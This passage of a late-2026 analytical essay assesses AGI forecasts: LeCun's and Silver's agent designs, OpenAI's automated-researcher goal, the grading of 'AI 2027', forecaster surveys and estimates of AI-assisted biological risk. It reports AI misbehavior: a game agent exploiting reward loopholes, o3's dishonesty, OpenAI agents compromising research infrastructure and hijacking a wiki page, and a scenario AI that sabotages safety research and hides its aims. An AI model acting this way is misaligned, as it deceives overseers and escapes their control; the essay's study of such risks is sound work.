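| Selfish drives outweigh social ones | The exact drives and their weights |
| The agent causes a catastrophe | Its abilities, its access to the world, the safeguards around it, and whether people notice earlier failures |

One open choice is who or what judges the agent. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, expects these failures to return in future systems because programmers write reward functions in code, not in ordinary language. But Silver and Sutton's reward network could include a language model that reads each plan and judges whether the user would want it. A good model would reject the paint shaker immediately. The agent might still learn to mislead the model, so Byrnes's general point still holds, but his simplest examples would no longer apply, and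 people might have more time to notice problems.

### The two designs in late 2026

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and started Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris. In Dina (2026), *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, he says he left to build world models and considers large language models a dead end. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that the company has $1.03 billion in funding and that recent papers from LeCun's circle found current models still brittle. In September 2026, AMI vice president Michael Rabbat said the company was in a "research and building phase" and declined to discuss its product plans (ClawBeat, *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets*, 2026).

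V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group at Meta released in June 2025, is the clearest partial version of the 2022 design. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* discusses it. The researchers trained a world model on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot video. Robot arms in two laboratories used the model to pick up and place objects. The system chose actions by comparing the scene the model predicted with a picture of the goal. This objective is far simpler than the one in LeCun's paper and includes no drive for empathy or praise, so the experiment tested the planning but not the safety claim.

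Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by its investor Sequoia Capital, describes reinforcement learning with no pre-training and no human data. Byrnes thinks today's language models generally behave decently because they learn to imitate people, and he expects agents that learn mainly from rewards to lack that protection. Ineffable's approach makes his critique more relevant, because an agent trained without any human data would have none of that protection.

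By late 2026, neither company had released the general agent its founder described, so the most serious part of Byrnes's argument remains untested. Smaller systems have confirmed the part about loopholes. In one well-known case, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to drive its burning boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race.

Language models are weaker evidence because they learn mostly from human text. In April 2025, Byrnes called the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 a minor training problem that companies would soon fix without new ideas. Reckless and deceptive behavior by AI agents in 2026 suggests that he was too optimistic, although it fits his broader view that more reinforcement learning leads to more of it.

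The critiques have had no visible effect on either program. Two years after Byrnes questioned whether anyone could specify a drive for empathy, LeCun was still proposing one as a main guardrail. In an interview that also covered recent incidents of AI agents going rogue, he said he wasn't worried about extinction at all (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Silver, by contrast, has said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

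### Surveys of general AI projects

A close reading of one design can't show whether that design will matter. In 2017 Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research group, tried to find every project working toward AGI. He searched journals, conference proceedings, websites and news articles, and found 45 projects in 30 countries. For each one he recorded the type of institution, country, size, stated goals, any military connections, whether it published its code, and how far it engaged with safety. Most projects belonged to companies or universities, and most showed no sign of active work on AGI safety. McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum repeated the survey in 2020 and found 72 active projects in 37 countries.

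Such a list tells policy makers whom to talk to, and Baum could reach his finding about safety without knowing which project would succeed. The list was less useful for predicting who would lead. Baum named DeepMind, OpenAI and Europe's Human Brain Project as the three largest projects. DeepMind and OpenAI became leaders, but the Human Brain Project ended in 2023, having produced tools for neuroscience but no general AI. In *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, O'Brien (2026) gives Anthropic and OpenAI as examples of leading developers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, just after the second survey.

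The survey could not have included Anthropic, which did not exist yet, but its choice of attributes was an avoidable limitation. None of the seven attributes covered a project's technical approach or how quickly its systems were improving. OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020, and its results suggested that larger language models would keep getting more capable. Those results were a better clue to the next few years than a project's country or its policy on publishing code.

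## OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher

Unlike LeCun and Silver, who published designs without dates, OpenAI set dates for its research intern and its automated researcher but published no design for either. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced the goals on a livestream in October 2025. *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (Ammon News, 2026) reports that he called them "plausible" and the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research program. "Plausible" could mean almost any probability, so the dates remained goals rather than forecasts.

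In April 2025, before OpenAI announced its plan, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published "AI 2027", the best-known assessment of such a plan. It tells the story of a company that automates its own research and may lose control of the resulting AI. It makes many predictions for specific dates, so by late 2026 readers could check much of it against events.

### Meeting the September 2026 deadline

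On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal, a research intern, which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of an AI agent's running time each) for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's working time. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers.

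These numbers measure how heavily the staff relied on agents, but eight hours that an agent spends on a dead end also count as a workday. Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI "set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements, and published the grade". It also pointed out that, under the definition, people still have to choose well-defined tasks and steer the system through them. Altman's 2025 phrase, "an intern-level AI research assistant", might also have fit a much weaker or much stronger system.

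OpenAI's figures on completed tasks are more informative. Agents succeeded more often in July than in January at several levels of difficulty. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. This fits the definition of an intern, since interns need help too. But the need for intervention and the tiny share of the agents' output that was high-level planning show how far the system was from an automated researcher. OpenAI warned that research as a whole probably would not speed up as much as these measures suggest, because the work that is hardest to automate becomes the bottleneck. Its researchers were running more experiments per person than ever before, but they also had much more computing power than in 2025.

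OpenAI could avoid most of this argument in March 2028 by asking an outside group to choose the tasks and the passing score well before then.

### How research could outrun safety

OpenAI wants the automated researcher to help improve AI systems, including its own successors. AI companies call this recursive self-improvement, because each system helps build a better one, which can then do the same. OpenAI admitted that it does not yet know how to go "all the way" to self-improvement safely, and that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace.

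Suppose a company produces a new generation of AI every six months, and its safety researchers need six months to find a fault, work out the cause and test a remedy. By the time the remedy is ready, the company's AI is one generation further on. If AI makes the rest of the company's research four times as fast but doesn't help the safety team, it will be four generations further on, and the remedy may no longer work.

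OpenAI replies that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. That would solve the problem if AI sped up both kinds of work equally, but there are reasons to doubt this. A computer can measure whether a new training method makes a model better at programming, but it is much harder to measure whether the model would behave well if it thought nobody was watching. An AI with a hidden fault might also pass that fault on to the successor it was helping to make safe.

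OpenAI had already struggled to control its agents. In July 2026 it discovered that some of them had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a training service and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its defenses. Fortune (2026) reported that another group of agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and OpenAI had failed to disclose this.

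OpenAI's published figures show how hard it is to slow research by restricting one model. In August, the company tightened the rules for its Astra model after early evidence of dangerous hacking ability. Within a week, the computing power researchers used to train Astra-class models fell by a further 59%, but their increased use of other models offset about 85% of the drop. To slow its research as a whole, a company would have to limit its total computing power.

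### The argument of "AI 2027"

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell the story of a fictional company called OpenBrain. They wrote it one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and when they reached the end they discarded it and started again. They drew on trends, war games and expert comments, and aimed for accuracy. At the time, they considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median estimates were somewhat later. *AI 2027* is therefore a scenario that contains forecasts, not a claim that superhuman AI will probably arrive in 2027.

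The argument begins with a measure called the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI. It fits a curve to show how the AI's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. An AI with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, however long the AI itself needs. In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and its data suggested faster growth since 2024.

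Kokotajlo and colleagues judged that the trend would continue and the doublings would speed up. That judgment greatly affects the date. Suppose an AI has a horizon of one hour and needs one of 2,000 hours, about a working year, to replace a programmer. Its horizon must then double 11 times.

| Assumption about the doublings | Time needed for 11 doublings |
|---|---|
| Each takes 7 months | 77 months |
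| Each takes 4 months | 44 months |
| The first takes 4 months, and each one after that takes 15% less time than the one before | 22 months |

Under the last assumption, even an infinite number of doublings would take less than 27 months. The AI would reach a horizon of a thousand working years only a few months after it reached a horizon of one working year. A critic who writes as titotal objected that such an assumption, with little evidence behind it, largely determined the result of the forecasting model behind "AI 2027". In its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo leads, argued that people have to make decisions that depend on these dates anyway, such as whether to go to law school. That is a fair defense of making a forecast, but it gives no reason to believe that the doublings will speed up.

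In the story, OpenBrain has an AI in March 2027 that programs better than the company's best engineers and can run in many thousands of copies. The step from long test tasks to automated programming assumes that real programming is similar enough to METR's tasks, which have clear goals and which a computer can usually score.

Besides programming, AI researchers must decide which experiments to run and wait for the results. Kokotajlo and colleagues allowed for this in their story, where 200,000 copies of the programming AI make OpenBrain's progress on algorithms only four times as fast, mainly because there is not enough computing power for all the experiments. By September 2027 a newer AI is better than any human at research, and the speedup reaches about 50 times. Kokotajlo and colleagues had to judge that AI would acquire what researchers call taste, a sense of which experiments are worth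 running, soon after it learned to program.

The newer AI has learned to get results and to appear honest, but has developed aims of its own. OpenBrain's staff find signs that it is sabotaging their safety research, but the evidence is inconclusive and a Chinese competitor is only about two months behind. In one ending, a committee decides to keep using the AI, which designs a successor loyal to it, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone. In the other, the committee goes back to an older kind of AI whose reasoning people can read, and humans keep control.

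Both endings follow from the same advances in capability, so predicting the catastrophe also requires judging whether training produces hidden aims, whether people can detect them, and whether people will stop when a rival is close behind.

### A slower forecast from within the project

FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the project's timelines, expected the wait for superhuman programmers to be about three times as long as the other forecasters expected. One of the project's methods was to estimate when AI would master a set of research engineering tests, then add time for the differences between those tests and real work. FutureSearch allowed more time for these differences. An engineer at an AI company has to work with a huge codebase, handle several projects that affect one another, and often wait weeks to learn whether an idea was any good.

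Six months later, FutureSearch cited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in support. When an interviewer asked him what was holding back AI agents, he replied, "Actually making it work."

The disagreement was about whether test results can substitute for evidence from real work, so more test results could not settle it. Settling it would take evidence from inside companies, and little of that was public until 2026.

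### Grading the first year

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the story with what had happened so far. It estimated the pace of progress on each measure relative to the story, then combined these estimates and put the overall pace at 58–66% of the story's.

| Measure | What "AI 2027" predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025, starting from 72% | 74.5% |
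| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Lead over the nearest American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule, so the graders averaged within each category first. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which were 10 to 25 points higher than the category-based figures. The graders had a good reason to prefer the lower figures, because computing power is a weaker measure of what AI can do than test results are.

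The time horizon is even less conclusive. It was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the project's model that matched the story's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the project's published curve, which contained an error.

AI's speed-up of software research had by far the lowest score, 17%. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, a blog that had criticized the grading, one of the graders explained that this was mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. The speed-up was growing, but from a lower starting point than the story assumed.

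Kokotajlo's group graded its own work, much as OpenAI did. But the group had published its predictions beforehand and released a spreadsheet of the results, so anyone who disagrees can grade the predictions again.

### What 421 forecasters expected

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, helped analyze a larger test of short-range forecasting. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict how far AI would advance by the end of 2025, and 421 replied. Most were early in their careers. Half of the respondents expected machines that could outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave such machines more than a 10% chance of causing something as bad as human extinction.

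| Question | At the start | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
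| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most of the tests. Their task was easier than the table suggests, because during the survey OpenAI announced a model, o3, that had already reached 24% on FrontierMath and 72% on SWE-bench Verified. They did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They predicted about half the revenue that companies earned and roughly three times as much public concern as there was, and they expected OpenAI to raise its rating for biological and chemical risks later than it did.

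People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the next year's test scores about as accurately as those who expected them later. A good record on such predictions is therefore little help in judging who is right about when human-level machines will arrive. Two people can agree about the scores and still disagree about whether an AI with those scores can do a researcher's job.

### Turning a pace into a date

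If a scenario puts a milestone 24 months away and events move at 65% of the scenario's pace, the milestone arrives after about 37 months (24 ÷ 0.65). At 75%, it arrives after 32 months.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead used this method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026). They estimated that progress was at roughly 70–90% of the pace predicted in "AI 2027", with 75% as their central figure. "AI 2027" predicted coding automation around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75% of that pace, it would take 28 months and arrive in August 2027, which matches their estimate of mid-2027. The rise from 65% is weak evidence that AI was speeding up, because the AI Futures Project had also changed what it measured, dropping the 2025 predictions about test scores and computing power. The project found the story's section on mid-2026 less accurate, since China had not merged its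 AI companies into one national effort as predicted.

The August update also included a forecast that did not depend on the story. It was based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that they worked twice as fast with AI as without it, a multiplier of 2, and that the gain (the multiplier minus one) was doubling every five months. He thought AI could replace them when the multiplier reached about 20. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the forecast date is May 2028.

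But the evidence for the starting value was poor. METR's studies suggested a multiplier between 1.04 and 1.2, and a survey of Anthropic's staff suggested 4. Starting from 1.2 gives a date in 2029, and starting from 4 gives September 2027. Kokotajlo also tried two other methods, based on time horizons and on revenue, and got dates similar to the one from his own estimate. That gave him some confidence, but he had chosen the inputs for all three methods.

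*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, his median was November 2027. Lifland had the same data but put his median at January 2030, with a 10% chance that such an AI would not arrive before October 2070.

### Why the pace may not stay constant

Dividing by 0.65 assumes that events will keep moving at 65% of the story's pace, which is doubtful for a process that may speed itself up. Suppose events move at 65% of the pace for 12 months, covering the first 7.8 months of a 24-month story. If AI then starts to help with research and the pace doubles to 130%, the remaining 16.2 months of the story take about 12.5 months. The milestone arrives after 24.5 months, almost on the original date, even though the 65% grade after one year was correct.

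A shortage of chips or electricity could have the opposite effect. In February the AI Futures Project moved its dates back by up to a year because it expected the supply of computing power and researchers to grow more slowly.

Evidence of acceleration emerged in November 2026. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

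Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling a company's overall progress requires much more than doubling the speed of its researchers. She works at METR but was not part of the team.

1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better software. If each used to contribute half and computing power keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
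2. Better software comes from researchers' work and from experiments, which use computing power. If the two matter equally, making software progress three times as fast without extra computing power requires nine times as much work. The range becomes four to nine times.
3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, so they need still more help to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess is that AI makes Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive.

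Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12, which agrees with Cotra's result. But her result depends heavily on her second step. If experiments matter less than she assumes, the same acceleration requires less help from AI.

The finding surprised Kokotajlo's group. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that the use of AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put this part of the story five months ahead of schedule. Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model, which forecast the fastest progress of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. Nine months earlier, in February, the speed-up of research had been the story's least accurate prediction. All the forecasters now thought that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if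 nobody deliberately slowed down.

METR's estimate warrants caution. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations". *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how many people changed their forecasts in the following weeks, though many others remained skeptical. Those who changed their minds were largely responding to one report, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

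### Can AI judge research?

An automated researcher must choose good experiments as well as run them. "TasteVal" (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested the first skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The AI designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for every participant, so programming skill would not affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing power as the best of 24 human experts on each task. By this measure, AI's efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

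"How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (Epoch AI, November 2026) reached a much less favorable conclusion. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

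Both results can be right because the tasks differ. In TasteVal, someone else had already chosen the question, and experiments showed whether an idea was good. Epoch AI's staff have to decide what is worth saying, which they can't settle by experiment. Research on AI capabilities is often like TasteVal, since experiments can show whether a new training method lowers the cost of reaching a given score. AI could therefore double a laboratory's progress without being able to do any employee's whole job.

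Safety research may depend more on the kind of judgment that AI still lacks. Researchers at Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of safety research proposals. For each pair, the AI has to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. "TASTE" (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) reports that the best model did this 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for a human researcher. In November, Sarah Wang tested three newer models and found that two scored close to chance and one below it.

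With only 92 pairs, getting a few answers right or wrong by chance can move a score by several points, and the experts' preferences may sometimes be wrong. Still, if AI is much better at choosing capability experiments than at judging safety proposals, OpenAI's automated researcher would speed up the dangerous work more than the work meant to make it safe. OpenAI could test this by publishing separate success rates for its capability and safety teams.

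### The unscored catastrophe

All these grades concern how capable AI is, how much money it earns and how much it speeds up research, not the prediction that people will lose control of it. Someone who accepted every date in "AI 2027" but expected safety to be easy would have made the same predictions about test scores and earned the same grades.

A little evidence bears on the story's claims about AI behavior. Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that by late 2025 AI in ordinary use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a chatbot telling a user to die. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The graders counted this only as a possible exception to the prediction, because users had partly provoked it. A year later, OpenAI's agents compromised the company's infrastructure. That incident shows that a company can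 temporarily lose control of its agents, but not that an AI can hide a long-term aim from the people who train it, as the catastrophe in the story requires.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count against the story, which placed the dangerous AI in September 2027.

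It may also be impossible to grade the later predictions fairly. Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have been conditional on companies going as fast as they technically can. In November, the group called for the whole industry to pause. If companies did pause, nobody could tell whether the forecasts had been right.

Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read "AI 2027". When his interviewer asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. OpenBrain's committee faces the same problem in the story. OpenAI also knew the argument, since a former employee had written it. Five months after Vance's interview, the company announced its goal of an automated AI researcher.

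## Forecasts of AI-assisted biological weapons

"AI 2027" gives dates for future AI capabilities and presents the catastrophe as a story. Researchers who worry about biological weapons have more often asked people directly how likely a catastrophe is. They are concerned about any future language model with enough knowledge of virology to guide someone through laboratory work, rather than one company's project. Companies that promised models useful to biologists were likely to build such a model whether or not they intended to.

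Few people have the skills to make a dangerous virus, and hardly any of them want to start an epidemic. If anyone could learn those skills by asking an AI model, someone who wants to start an epidemic could learn them too.

### Asking experts for probabilities

In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make forecasts more accurate, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then gave conditional forecasts, which estimated the same chance assuming that AI models had gained a particular ability. The institute asked about 13 abilities, including matching the best of five teams of virologists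 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong.

| What the experts assumed | Median probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers about the models' abilities. The medians in the second and third rows are odd, because helping half of all beginners to make a virus sounds far more dangerous than a good test score, yet it has the lower median. The gap is small enough to be noise, but it suggests that respondents were reacting to the general idea of more capable AI and did not distinguish finely between abilities.

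The safeguards would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the AI had added, or about nine-tenths. AI companies would have to stop users from tricking models into answering forbidden questions, and keep the models' weights private so that nobody could strip out the protections. Governments would require companies that sell custom DNA to screen their customers and orders. This estimate applies only to the case where half of non-experts can make a virus, so it doesn't show how the safeguards would change the 1.5% figure.

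These answers supported policies that some people were already pursuing. Anthropic strengthened its protections against biological misuse in May 2025 under its own capability thresholds, before the institute published the study.

### When the condition came true early

Most respondents did not expect AI to match the top virology team until after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do so.

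A conditional forecast can survive a mistake like this because the date and the danger are separate judgments. Let *p* be the chance that AI passes the test in time, and *q* the risk of an epidemic if it does not. The overall risk is then

*p* × 1.5% + (1 − *p*) × *q*.

In a memo on the study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute specified that the test result would come in the first quarter of 2026. Suppose a respondent gave that a 5% chance, so *p* is 5%. For the overall risk to be 0.3%, *q* must be about 0.24%. Once the respondent learns that AI has passed, *p* becomes 100%, *q* no longer matters, and the overall estimate rises to 1.5%. It would rise to the same figure if *p* had been 1% or 15%, so the respondent's bad guess about timing doesn't affect the updated estimate.

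A rise in annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5% increases the minimum expected deaths from 300 to 1,500 a year. If the annual risk stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 14% at the higher rate and 3% at the lower.

The formula also provides a consistency check. Because *q* cannot be negative, nobody could consistently hold both figures and give the test result more than a 20% chance by early 2026 (0.3 ÷ 1.5). Most respondents pass this check because they expected the result to take years longer. But the two medians may come from different people, so the calculation may not describe any actual respondent.

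A harder problem, which Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, is that a conditional forecast is not a statement about cause. For example, the economy may be bad after a change of government because it was already bad and voters threw out the old government over it. Similarly, someone who expected AI to pass the virology test in the 2030s may have pictured the AI of the 2030s, which would be better at everything else too. If the test was easier for AI than they thought, passing it is weaker evidence of danger, and the 1.5% estimate is too high.

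A later survey suggests that this happened. After o3 had passed the test, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to estimate the risk for 2028. Their median estimate was still 0.3%, even though the question covered a slightly wider event, an outbreak causing either 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. They were a different group, and companies had added some safeguards by then. Even so, if passing the test made an epidemic five times as likely, well-informed people would probably have raised their estimates. The 1.5% is better evidence of what experts thought the test meant than of the risk today.

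### Beginners in the laboratory

A model can answer questions about experiments without being much help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. To measure how much models help novices, the nonprofit Active Site ran a randomized trial in the summer of 2025, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks like those involved in building a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Neither group was taught the techniques or told which materials to use.

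Parry and colleagues had asked their 77 respondents to predict how many participants would complete the three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |

The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, though there were only 17 of them. This may be because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

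The percentages represent five people in one group and four in the other, so they cannot rule out a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models of mid-2025 probably helped a little, and a very large effect is unlikely. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

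When 65 of the forecasters learned the results, 26 lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also gave estimates for the case in which a new trial found that 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% without it. The median of those estimates was 0.7%.

The UK government's AI Security Institute reported more worrying results. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts with AI models were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. The institute also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help. The planning results are consistent with Active Site's, because many people who can get a good plan from a model still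 cannot carry it out.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) give a reason to doubt many readers' conclusion that a lack of hands-on skill held back participants in the Active Site trial. They and their colleagues at SecureBio and the research organization RAND reexamined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials, which needs only a computer, before doing any laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those. By the new count, only 29 had both the right materials and the right method, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore as high as 41%, not 21%.

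Those 29 may have been unusually able, so 41% is probably too high for beginners in general. But the models' bad advice clearly deprived many participants of a chance to succeed, and the reanalysis found that models released in 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. They also answer badly worded questions better. So the trial is a poor guide to what a beginner could do with a late-2026 model. Finding out whether better advice leads to more laboratory successes will require another trial.

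The trial also measured only how much models help beginners. One of its organizers, writing for METR (2026), notes that a model might matter more to a team of trained biologists attempting something new. A trial with such teams would be much harder to run, since experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define. The organizer also thinks the trial may have understated what people could do with more practice, as 40% of participants never showed a model a picture of their work. Four new leading models came out during the trial.

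### The forecasters' record

The institute had already tested how far such forecasts should be trusted. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how the institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months in 2022 to make predictions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, and to try to persuade one another. They did not reach agreement about AI. The median superforecaster gave it a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%.

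By 2025, events had settled 38 of the 172 questions, and the institute scored the forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. On four questions about AI, three on test scores and one on the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%. Both groups had been too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underrate all new technology.

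The experts did better on AI, but the scores give little reason to think they are also more likely to be right about extinction. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. The survey by AI Digest found much the same about forecasts of human-level AI. Individual forecasters in the tournament also did no better than a simple formula that continued the existing trend. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than the formula.

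The institute now runs a standing panel of experts, and one of its questions already has an answer. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year over 15 years. According to Alexander, top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. In September OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, that its AI agents had found ("Why would you ruin your career?", Live Science, September 2026). Events given a 5% chance should happen about one time in 20, so one such case proves little, but forecasters have underestimated AI in this way year after year.

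The biological forecasts show why raising every estimate of risk from AI to correct for this could be a mistake. Respondents expected AI to pass the virology test later than it did, but they also overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. The first error makes the estimated risk too low and the second makes it too high, and nobody knows which is larger.

### Probabilities for events that have never happened

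Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate the probability of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and an astronomer can estimate the probability of an asteroid strike using physics. Forecasters of human extinction by AI have neither a record of similar cases, called a reference class, nor a tested theory. Their estimates are personal judgments, and Narayanan and Kapoor call presenting them as measurements "pseudo-quantification".

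The objection partly applies to biology. A reference class for human-caused epidemics exists, but it is tiny. Many virologists think that a laboratory or vaccine-trial accident caused the influenza outbreak of 1977, which killed an estimated 700,000 people. One such event in about 80 years is a rate of just over 1% a year, four times the experts' baseline. The origin of Covid-19 is still in dispute, and counting it would double the rate. There are no past cases for estimating the effect of AI on that rate.

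The outcome in 2028 will also do little to show which forecast is better. A forecast of 0.3% implies a 99.7% chance of no such epidemic that year, and a forecast of 1.5% implies a 98.5% chance, so a year without one would be consistent with both.

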